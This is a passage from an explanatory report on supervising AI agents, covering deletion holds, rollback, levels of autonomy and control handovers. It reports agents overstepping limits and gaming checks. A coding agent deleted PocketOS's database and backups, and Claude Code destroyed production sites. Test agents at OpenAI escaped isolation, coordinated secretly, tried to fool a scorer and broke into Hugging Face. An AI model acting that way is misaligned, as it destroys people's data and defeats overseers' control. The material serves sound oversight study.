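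Staged release works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. If 1% of customers is 100 people, a fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first hour.

Copies give the best protection of the five, as long as the work stays inside them. If the test agent had emptied its own copy of the orders, the team would have lost nothing. But an agent that tests payment code on a copy can still email real customers if the copy includes their addresses. The review before merging is also an approval gate, so a tired reviewer can let a bad change through.

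### A 20-minute hold

Suppose an agent is allowed to change 20 customer records a minute and makes the same mistake in each one. If nobody notices for 15 minutes, the agent will have changed 300 records. But if every change waits 20 minutes before it becomes final, the oldest one still has five minutes left, so the supervisor can cancel all 300.

Five minutes may not be enough, because the developer in the earlier example needed seven minutes to understand the problem, decide and act. With that response time, two minutes' worth of changes, or 40 records, would become final. A button that freezes all pending changes would help, because the supervisor could press it immediately and investigate afterwards. If nobody notices the mistake, the hold only postpones the damage by 20 minutes.

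The hold can fail completely if there is a second route into the database. If the agent happens to use an older interface that still makes changes final at once, all 300 records will be final by the time the problem is detected. The supervisor may then be worse off than with no hold, because the list of pending changes is empty and it looks as if nothing has happened.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database when a coding agent deleted a storage volume. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the volume to try to fix it. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds. It removed both the live data and the backups on the same volume, and the newest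 copy PocketOS could still use was three months old. The company's founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway, the company's cloud provider, already held deletions for 48 hours when people made them in the web dashboard, but not when programs requested them through the API, Railway's interface for software. Railway's explanation, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send one deletion request through the API.

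The gap was publicly known. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong production volume through the same interface on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and that the deletion was permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so the hold would have helped just as much with an ordinary human mistake.

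PocketOS was luckier. On 27 April, two days after his public post, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. These presumably allowed the recovery, though he doesn't say so directly. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, and it also delays the deletion of backups.

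Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar loss. Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to manage two websites through Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole computing setup. The agent destroyed both sites, a database holding two and a half years of records, and the database's backup snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

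In both cases the customer's own backups were deleted along with the data, but the provider had another way to restore it. Two cases that made the news can't show how often providers are able to restore deleted data. It would be safer to keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete.

### What a hold costs

A delay before deletion can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway user meirelon reported a fault because deleted volumes kept appearing in lists. The deletions had worked and the volumes were in their 48-hour wait, but meirelon thought the requests had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful way to delete the data. The display needs to show pending changes clearly to programs as well as people.

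Another customer asked Railway to remove a volume immediately, and Railway's support bot answered that nobody could shorten the wait (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). This is inconvenient for someone who wants the data gone, but it also means an agent can't persuade support to skip the hold.

The undo also has to work. The user in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) accidentally deleted a development database and reattached its volume during the wait. Railway listed the volume as ready, but the user still couldn't browse it. The loss exposed the problem but did little harm, because it was only development data. Grigorev now plans to test his database restores regularly.

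A hold can also end before anyone is back at work. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour hold ends at six on Sunday evening.

### Delays for machines and delays for people

Stock markets use much shorter delays for a different purpose. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This "speed bump" gives the exchange time to update its prices before very fast traders can exploit the old ones. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is roughly 700 times as long.

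Batch auctions also reduce the advantage of speed. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Being a microsecond faster then gains a trader almost nothing, because all orders from the same interval count equally.

Both designs put machines on more equal terms with each other, but the delays they add, like the five-second pause of 2010, are too short for a person to supervise anything. A ten-second delay may still give an automated monitor enough time to check a deletion requested by an agent before it runs, but it helps a person only if the monitor can extend the delay when it finds a problem.

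### Snapshots, versions and sagas

Rollback returns data or systems to an earlier recorded state. The simplest method is to restore a snapshot of everything. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules. With daily snapshots, a restore discards up to a day of changes, good and bad. Versioned data avoids much of this loss by keeping each record's earlier values, so a supervisor can restore one record and leave the rest alone. Versioning takes more storage, and someone has to work out which records to restore.

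Many actions reach beyond one database, so restoring old values isn't enough to undo them. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to keep long database jobs from holding up shorter ones. A saga splits a long job into smaller transactions and lets other work run between them. The system guarantees that either all of these transactions finish or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did.

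For example, an online shop could handle an order as a saga with three steps:

1. Reserve the item. To compensate, release it.
2. Charge the customer's card. To compensate, refund the charge.
3. Book a courier. To compensate, cancel the booking.

If the courier booking fails, the system refunds the card and then releases the item, working backwards through the completed steps.

Compensation can fail too, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each step idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. For example, "make sure that order 1843 has one refund of $40" is safe to repeat, but repeating "refund $40" could refund the customer twice. Microsoft also warns that compensation depends on the application and may not restore the original state. A refund returns the customer's $40 but not any overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime.

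### When one agent's undo damages another's work

Suppose a shop has 100 units of a product. One agent records a sale of 10, leaving 90, and a second records a sale of 5, leaving 85. The supervisor then discovers that the first sale was a mistake. Restoring the number from before that sale would put the stock back to 100 and erase the second agent's valid sale. Compensating for the mistake by adding 10 to the current number gives the correct stock of 95.

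Undoing the mistake gets harder if the second agent acted on it. If that agent saw 90 units and ordered more from the supplier, correcting the stock count doesn't cancel the order. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) describe the same problem for databases in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. If one transaction has read data that another wrote, undoing the writer may require undoing the reader, and then everything that relied on the reader, a chain they call cascading aborts.

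Databases usually avoid having to undo later work that relied on a cancelled change by preventing anyone from reading changes that aren't final. Korth and colleagues consider this unreasonable for long jobs, because everyone else would have to wait. They propose compensating for the original action instead, which leaves the later work in place and aims for a consistent state, though it may not be the state that would have existed without the action. This requires decisions that can't be built into a general undo command. If a customer returns goods, for example, the shop still has to decide whether to cancel the supplier order that the sale triggered and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list.

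A 20-minute hold raises the same problem. If other agents can see the pending changes, they may build on a mistake that the supervisor later cancels. If they can't, they work from data that may be 20 minutes out of date. Old data may be fine for an agent that only displays order totals, but an agent that sells the last item in stock needs to see pending sales.

In the example of the developer with three agents, restoring the backup would leave the server agent's false report in place and remove any orders that colleagues had added since the last backup. Before restoring it, the developer would need to know who had changed the database since that backup and who had read it after 10:09.

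### Actions nobody can take back

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between rolling back an agent's stored facts, a half-finished task, and effects on the outside world. It describes the last as the most important and the rarest. Restoring an agent's memory to yesterday's version, for example, does not reverse a payment that left the bank this morning.

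Delaying an action is better protection than reversing it when the reversal may not undo the harm. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but the recipient may already have spent the money. Readers may have acted on a false message before the correction arrives. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong person, deleting the email doesn't remove what that person has read or copied. The "undo" button in some email programs works only because the program waits a few seconds before sending.

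In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue for shared rollback infrastructure, which would include ways to undo agents' actions and to request that they be undone. They suggest that two parties could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Operators of message systems could also withdraw a harmful prompt before it spreads from agent to agent. Parts of this infrastructure already exist, such as banks' systems for voiding fraudulent payments.

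They expect businesses to resist, because a merchant can't predict demand if customers' agents keep reversing orders. They also warn of moral hazard, because developers and users may supervise agents less carefully if someone else pays to undo the mistakes. Insurance premiums or deductibles could leave part of the cost with the user. Moral hazard seems more serious for shared services than for a team's own backups, since the team would still lose its own time.

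Rollback rules could apply in separate channels for agent traffic. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers could attract agents to these channels by offering higher rate limits than on ordinary ones. Supervisors would then be better able to undo agents' actions, but the agents would also act faster. This trade-off is worthwhile only if most of their actions can be undone.

### Agents with built-in undo

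Several systems build undo into the agent itself. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier ones. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. *POLAR* adds a recovery plan that a person can inspect before approving an action. That would be useful at an approval gate, because a reviewer can understand "no recovery path" next to a deletion much more easily than the command itself.

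Other systems also restore the agent's working memory. If the database alone were restored, the test agent's memory would still show the leftover records as cleared. If its memory were restored too, the agent might repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both and keeps a record of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a return to an earlier state, along with a lesson about what went wrong. This works only if the agent detects the mistake, which the test agent might not have done because its checks had passed.

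*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from faults. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the remote service carried out a change, such as a wire transfer, but the agent received an error instead of a confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in only 46.7% of the matching runs with a fault.

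Simply trying again duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The most successful remedy was an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeat. On the three of 12 services that checked the keys, agents that could do the task under normal conditions always recovered without duplicates. Across all the tasks, however, the keys raised recovery only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A journal kept on the agent's side made almost no difference, because it couldn't show whether the service had made the change.

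The main study used two small Llama models that are far weaker than current leading agents, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models. Even a better model can't confirm that a transfer went through if the service offers no way to check. Despite the benchmark's name, the main study tested whether agents could finish a task without repeating an action, not whether they could reverse a bad decision, which is what the developer needed at 10:31.

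### Should agents work at a human pace?

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reviews research on meaningful human control, an idea that came from debates about autonomous weapons. One definition it cites requires that people can make informed choices in time to influence a system. Applied strictly, this definition would limit autonomous systems to a pace that people can supervise. The main argument for such a limit is that a person can't sensibly take responsibility for an action that is over before they can understand it.

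Applying such a rule to every action would remove most of the value of using many agents. At the everyday rate given earlier, 20 agents take 50 actions a minute. A supervisor who spends 33 seconds on each decision, as people did with the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, could handle fewer than two a minute. The agents would run at less than a twenty-fifth of their normal speed. An exchange can slow all its traders equally, but a firm that slowed only its own agents would be at a disadvantage against firms that didn't.

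The rule could also help attackers, who wouldn't follow it. If an intruder's software needs ten minutes to copy a customer database, a defender who waits seven minutes for each of two approvals is too late.

Supporters can reply that the limits need to cover only consequential actions. Liu and Xu recommend sorting tasks into risk tiers, similar to the alert tiers described earlier, and leaving the final decision on high-risk ones to people. Abdelwahab likewise advises engineers to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Reviewing only irreversible actions would greatly reduce the supervisor's workload. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own sample, 20 agents produce one about every two and a half minutes. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing them takes 22% of the supervisor's time.

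This also answers much of the objection about attackers. Blocking an account or withdrawing a credential is usually easy to reverse, so a defending agent could do it immediately and have a person review it afterwards. An attacker might trigger false alarms to lock out the firm's own staff, so automatic blocks need a quick review. Some systems, such as those in a hospital, may be too important for an agent to block without asking.

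The reply is persuasive as long as something can reliably identify the consequential actions. Small changes can add up, so a rule that examines each change separately could let through all 300 wrong customer records. The agent may also misjudge the stakes. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had acted, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the company's test environment. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if this one is accurate, a rule that relied on the agent's assessment would have treated the deletion as low-risk. Railway's new hold doesn't depend on that assessment, because it applies to volume deletions from both the dashboard and the API.

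## Changing how much control people hold

Railway's hold applies to every volume deletion, however reliable the agent has been. A team can also adjust control as work goes on, giving an agent more freedom after a good run and less after a mistake. After each change, people and agents may act on an outdated idea of who is in charge.

### Scales of control

Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists its ten levels. The table applies them to the leftover records that made the test agent's checks fail.

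| Level | How the team gets rid of the leftover records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer works out the deletion and gives the computer a command to run |
| 2 | The agent lists the options |
| 3 | The agent lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The agent selects an option, and the developer may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The agent selects an option and carries it out if the developer approves |
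| 6 | The agent announces the deletion in plenty of time for the developer to stop it |
| 7 | The agent deletes the records and tells the developer |
| 8 | The agent deletes the records and tells the developer only if asked |
| 9 | The agent deletes the records and decides what to tell the developer |
| 10 | The agent decides whether to delete anything and whether to mention it |

At 10:09 the test agent was formally at level 7, because its window showed the deletion. The developer missed it, so in practice they learned no more than they would have at level 8. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told. The scale therefore combines who has the right to decide with what the person is told, and a team may want to change one without the other.

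Tsamados and colleagues find no proper guidance on applying the scale to different situations. They add that Sheridan later called it a rudimentary idea for thinking about machines and people, and said he never meant it as a guideline. The National Academies also report that Endsley and Kaber defend such scales, arguing that they give the term "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers test how each way of sharing control affects people.

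In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. For example, the server agent could search the payment records and trace a double charge by itself, but leave the choice of refund to a person.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant advises while the agent leads, and can pause the agent or request changes but may have no direct way to take over. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale, the user at the fourth level is an approver,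 who hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations, and the user at the fifth is an observer, who can only watch.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

### Why one number is not enough

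Suppose the developer's team sets new rules after losing the orders. The last column of the table shows the level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale from the team's point of view.

| Action | Who gathers and analyses information | Who chooses | Who carries it out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a web page | Website agent | Website agent | Website agent | 7 |
| Clear a private copy of the orders | Test agent | Test agent | Test agent | 7 |
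| Change the shared database | Test agent | Test agent, if the developer approves | Test agent | 5 |
| Refund a double charge | Server agent | Accounts team, after a suggestion from the agent | Accounts team | 3 |
| Draft a code repair | Server agent's helper | Helper, if the server agent approves | Helper | 8 |

The average level is 6. It would still be 6 if the team swapped the levels for web pages and refunds, but then the server agent could pay out money unasked, and the website agent could only suggest a new font.

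Feng and colleagues' framework allows an agent's user to be another agent. In the last row, the server agent is the helper's approver, so the helper has supervision, but none from a person. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" that describe an agent's behavior to other developers and agents. A certificate for this system would need at least one entry for each row.

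A full table of levels doesn't show how much harm an action can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses a separate scale for agency, the reach of the actions available to an agent. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the tool and how hard rollback is in practice, not on who authorised it. If the developer approves a deletion, the team knows whom to ask about it, but that doesn't make the records easier to recover.

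### Transferring control step by step

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification (TS 8200) from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines terms for describing changes in who controls a system. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a function. A span of control is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. In a control transfer, one controller disengages by releasing control points and another engages by taking them over.

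A transfer of control can be partial. For example, the developer might take over the test agent's right to change shared data but leave it in charge of its own files. The transfer doesn't correct anything by itself, since a developer who gains write access to the database still has to restore the orders.

When a developer takes over a database from an AI agent, the order in which their write access changes matters. If the agent loses access before the developer gets it, nobody can repair the database in the meantime. If the developer gets it first, both can write, and the agent may undo the developer's repair. A short gap is usually safer than an overlap for a database, but not for a moving vehicle.

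Suppose the team later comes to trust the test agent and lets it change shared records and report afterwards, which is level 7. One afternoon it tries to delete 3% of the orders. A change of level could then go like this:

1. Trigger. A circuit breaker blocks the deletion, and a preset rule moves the agent's changes to shared data down to level 5, where each one needs approval.
2. Authority. The breaker and everyone on the team may lower the level, but only the database's owner may raise it.
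3. Transfer of information. The developer receives the blocked command, the agent's task, its recent changes to the database and a list of anything still pending.
4. Confirmation. The database confirms that it now refuses unapproved changes from the agent, and the developer confirms that they are handling its requests.
5. Trial period. After someone has fixed the cause, the agent proposes changes and the developer records how many of them are wrong.
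6. Return of autonomy. The owner raises the level for one kind of change at a time and tells both the team and the agents.

ISO/IEC counts every uncertain state as unsafe. On that principle, only a person repairing the shared database should write to it between the trigger and the two confirmations. The developer's confirmation is easy to forget, but without it the agent may wait at an approval gate that nobody is watching, as the server agent did for 14 minutes.

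ISO/IEC also asks designers to consider the burden of a transfer, including the time it takes and its side effects. For a person, much of that burden is the time needed to catch up with the agent's work, so an early warning can help more than a fast switch.

### Mode confusion

A person who is wrong about a system's mode may give it a sensible command with a disastrous result. In 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The effect of the 2003 order to bring the Patriot launchers "to ready" similarly depended on the firing mode, which the crew had left on automatic.

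Systems of AI agents can have far more modes than a cockpit. If three agents can each take three kinds of action, and each agent has one of three levels of human control for each kind, there are 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations. Nobody can keep track of them from memory, especially if levels also change after a timeout or a software update. A label such as "autonomous" at the top of the screen doesn't help much. The display should show the consequence next to the command, for example "deletes immediately" or "asks you first".

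Agents can have outdated information too. Suppose the database starts rejecting the test agent's changes, but the agent's instructions still permit them. The agent may treat the rejection as a fault and look for another way to make the changes, much as the PocketOS agent responded to a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. Telling the agent about the new level makes this less likely, but the database must still enforce it.

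### Two thresholds instead of one

Teams that change an agent's level of autonomy after incidents need a gap between the threshold for lowering it and the threshold for raising it. Without one, the level could keep switching back and forth. Most thermostats avoid this problem by turning the heating on slightly below the target temperature and off slightly above it.

Suppose each incident adds one point to an agent's score, the score halves every hour, and the agent loses autonomy at 1.5 points. Two incidents ten minutes apart bring the score to about 1.9. If the agent regains autonomy as soon as the score drops below 1.5, it waits only 20 minutes, and a single new incident takes the autonomy away again. If the score first has to fall to 0.5, the agent waits nearly two hours. Each switch takes up the supervisor's time and creates another chance of mode confusion, so some extra waiting is worthwhile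 if it reduces the number of switches.

A low score is also weaker evidence when the agent has little freedom. If a person checks every change, the agent may cause no incidents because that person rejects its bad proposals. The people running the trial therefore have to count wrong proposals as well as actual harm.

The run of good proposals required before removing the approval gate may also need to be longer than it seems. An agent that gets one proposal in 50 wrong has a 67% chance of making 20 good ones in a row. To cut that chance below 5%, the team would have to require 149 in a row, which would take almost a year if the agent changes shared data three times a week. For actions this rare, keeping the approval gate permanently makes more sense, since three decisions a week take little time.

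### Who should change the level?

Researchers call automation adaptable if a person changes its level and adaptive if the system does. An adaptive system may change the level at a set time or in response to a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, a physiological measure or a model of the person.

The National Academies report that adaptable automation lets people anticipate and prepare for changes, and can increase trust, awareness and acceptance. Calhoun's 2021 review found that direct comparisons generally favoured it for workload, performance and preference, although there were few studies. Its weakness is that people may be too busy to change the level when it matters most, or may not know that they should. At 10:09, for example, the developer was allowed to restrict the test agent but had no reason to consider doing so.

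The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is an example of adaptive automation. It takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies say the system has saved several lives, but warn that it may make pilots more complacent.

For agents, automatic changes should go in the opposite direction, with the system taking control away from the automation. It would be reasonable to let the system lower an agent's autonomy but require a person to raise it, because a mistaken increase could lose the team's data, while a mistaken reduction usually causes a delay.

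Automatic reductions can still overwhelm the supervisor. At the working and review rates given earlier, if an alarm made three agents ask before every action, they would slow to about a quarter of their normal speed. So the reduction should cover only the kind of action that caused the alarm, unless the supervisor wants everything to slow down.

Supervisors can make large changes more easily with plays, which are preset packages of behaviour. With one command, an "incident" play could block writes to shared data and hold outgoing messages while still allowing file edits. The National Academies cite studies in which plays reduced workload and worked well for controlling several unmanned aircraft, even in conditions that the plays didn't quite fit. They also warn that supervisors who give only high-level commands may become less aware of the details and less likely to notice when they need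 to intervene.

### Regular periods of manual work

Kaber and Endsley (2004) tested the level of automation and its timing together. People performed a control task alongside a monitoring task. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level helped with the control task 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and people did the task manually for the rest. The study also included fully manual and fully automated conditions.

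Intermediate levels of automation gave people better situation awareness, but low-level automation produced the best performance on the control task. When automation ran for more of the time, people found the control task less demanding and did better at monitoring. According to the National Academies' summary, the level of automation mainly affected awareness and the time spent under it mainly affected workload. A team that gives its supervisors more manual work will therefore probably increase their workload, and can't rely on that alone to keep them aware of what the agents are doing.

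An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) gave a more encouraging result. During three half-hour sessions of simulated flight, people did two tasks by hand while automation checked the engines. At first they caught few of the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, some of them checked the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over.

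The National Academies cite other studies in which periods of manual work reduced workload, kept people more engaged or helped them retain skills. The reduced workload doesn't contradict Kaber and Endsley, because the studies generally differ in what they compare mixed manual and automated work with. But ten minutes of checking simulated engines refreshes most of what there is to know about that task, whereas a developer who writes one payment test by hand learns something about the database and much less about the other two agents.

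### A model of when to take back control

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat choosing the level of human control as a mathematical problem. Their model has two regimes. In one, a person directs the project with help from AI, and in the other the AI works autonomously. The controller chooses what productive work to do, how much effort to spend on checking, and how urgently to switch regimes. The first two choices apply only while the person is in charge.

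The controller sets a switching rate *ν* instead of an exact time for the switch. At a constant rate, the chance of a switch within a period *h* is:

1 − *e*^(−*νh*)

If *ν* is 2 per hour, the average wait is half an hour, and there is a 63% chance of a switch within that time. Takeover and the return to autonomy have separate rates, so takeover can be quick and the return slow, much as with two thresholds.

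Incidents come in two types. A state incident is a false belief or report about the project, and an action incident is an invalid action. Each incident makes further ones of either type more likely for a while, in what mathematicians call a Hawkes process. In the simulations, the rate for each type is:

*incident rate = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × effect of recent incidents*

Checking effort runs from 0 to 1. Full effort stops incidents from setting off others but leaves the baseline unchanged. The controller tries to maximise the project's benefits minus the costs of work, checking, instability and switching.

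Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these choices in simulated projects. It could observe the project's state and the record of incidents, but not the true risk. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better.

| Who makes the decisions | Project starts under AI control | Project starts under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
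| Trained program with a memory of when incidents happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Trained program without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Person throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |

The program that switched control did better than both fixed arrangements when it had a good memory of incidents. Without that memory, it did worse than a person who stayed in charge throughout, so switching control by a poor rule can be worse than not switching at all.

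The best amount of human control also depended heavily on the model's assumptions. For projects that started under AI control, the best share of time under human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6% when the effect of past incidents increased from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal strength. It fell from 76.0% to 13.7% when the fixed cost of human work increased from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value. A team that doesn't know these quantities for its own agents can't take a recommended share from the model.

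Higher switching fees kept the program longer in the regime it started in. Raising the fee from half to twice its normal value cut the average number of switches from 1.3 to 0.9 when the program started in the AI regime, and from 1.9 to 0.7 when it started in the human regime. This supports a gap between the thresholds when the fee for a handover is high, but the model includes no comparison of one threshold with two.

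The model's design also limits how much supervision can help. The baseline rates alone produce an average of 4.8 incidents per run, which checking cannot prevent. The total was 5.1 incidents with cheap human work and 6.2 with expensive human work. If good supervision also prevented first mistakes in practice, the model would underestimate its benefit.

Other assumptions make taking back control look easier than it is. The controller learns of every incident immediately, whereas the developer took 22 minutes to discover the deletion. Switching carries a penalty, but the person needs no time to reorient before being fully effective. The model has a single AI that never changes, and the severity of incidents doesn't depend on checking. Yan and colleagues also say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their switching rates can't guarantee.

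There is some evidence that incidents cluster. Models that used incident history predicted failures better than matched models that didn't, both in 950 runs of a benchmark and in 78 coding sessions held back for testing. But the coding sessions contained only 52 incidents, and an earlier test on 26 of the sessions was inconclusive. Incidents may also cluster because some tasks are harder throughout, in which case checking after the first mistake wouldn't necessarily prevent the second.

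One of the coding sessions illustrates the decision. An agent working on a Microsoft software project tried to read a script from the wrong location 5.3 minutes into the session, although an earlier search had found the right one. At 8.4 minutes it reported that a login step for npm, a tool that installs code packages, was missing. It had already inspected the file that contained the step. Yan and colleagues class the first mistake as an action incident and the second as a state incident. A supervisor who saw the first could have taken over, checked later claims more carefully or let the agent continue. The example doesn't validate the model, because nobody tested these responses in that session and nothing in it shows that the first mistake caused the second.

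### Control exercised in advance

If agents act too fast for live supervision, people may have to exercise most of their control before the work begins. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes a written agenda with four kinds of content. For the test agent, it might look like this:

- Purpose: check that the payment code works.
- Authorisation boundary: change only the private copy of the orders.
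- Considerations: colleagues rely on the shared data, and their work matters more than finishing the tests quickly.
- Escalation trigger: stop and ask if existing records make a check fail.

The agent works within this agenda, and a person later inspects the agent's record and revises the agenda. Other safeguards have to enforce the boundaries, because a written rule doesn't stop an agent that misreads or loses it.

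Advance control can also address harm that no single action reveals. In the paper's example, an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. A person approving each refusal separately probably wouldn't notice the pattern. A rule in the agenda that gives students priority might prevent it, and a weekly inspection could show that the rule is needed.

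The main objection, raised by Tsamados and colleagues, is that new circumstances are bound to arise and can undermine interventions that people prepared in advance. It is also hard to specify when a system should hand back control if its environment has many unknowns. They favour closer collaboration, in which people and AI can divide the work differently as the situation changes.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a person who can only stop a system, such as by accepting or rejecting a planned route; one who makes a single decision at the end, such as choosing from several routes; and one who contributes throughout, such as by answering questions about the trip as the planner works. They argue that contributing throughout has the greatest potential for reliability, because the person can correct problems before the final result. They say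 it also makes the process less predictable, and so harder to explain afterwards.

Chiodo and colleagues base this argument on a mathematical model in which the person answers instantly. The model shows what people could contribute with enough time, but it leaves out the main difficulty with fast agents, which is that people take time to answer. Involving a person repeatedly suits planning a website feature much better than running a stream of database commands.

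The anticipatory approach still includes live intervention, through escalation triggers meant to bring a person in. It risks creating an illusion of control, in which people write agendas and sign inspection records without changing what the agent does. The paper covers only oversight by one person or role and leaves negotiation between agents to later work. It recommends postponing high-risk uses if agents can't meet its conditions for effective oversight.

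Only advance control could have stopped the deletion at 10:09 from emptying the database. A team can also prepare for some surprises by refusing every action it hasn't explicitly allowed, so that an agent has to ask before doing anything unexpected. This wouldn't have caught the server agent's false report at 10:23, because searching the database and reporting the result were both allowed. Unless someone had thought to write a check for missing orders, only a person following the work could have questioned the result.

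## Who may stop the system: authority, law and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

A person who doubts an agent's report also needs the authority to stop the agent's work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the same behaviour about six weeks before. In late June, on-call staff looked into the behaviour and let the work continue.

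The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

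### Two timelines

The table shows the agents' actions alongside what people at OpenAI knew and did. It follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which gives times in UTC.

| Date | Agents | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reach the internet and leave each other messages | An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | Scan the internal network | An alert leads on-call staff to the test and its message board, and they advise that it needn't stop |
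| 4–5 July | Overload a shared software store until it fails | Responders find that agents had taken administrator control, and take the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Get back onto the internet and start a new message board | Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 16–17 July | Work their way into OpenAI's own network | Staff learn of Hugging Face's public disclosure and ask, as a customer, whether it affects OpenAI's data |
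| 19 July | Gain administrator control of a research cluster | An alert arrives at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Lose their accounts and message boards | Responders connect their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was sorting its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its account on 16 July, still without knowing which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's own alert came six days after the attack ended.

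The agents first obtained private data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, about two and a half days before the last action that Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Agents keep running through weekends, but three dates are too few to establish that weekend staffing caused the delays.

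The attack also slowed without anyone deciding to stop it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. These included the runs of every central coordinator they had identified.

### Missing signals and unused ones

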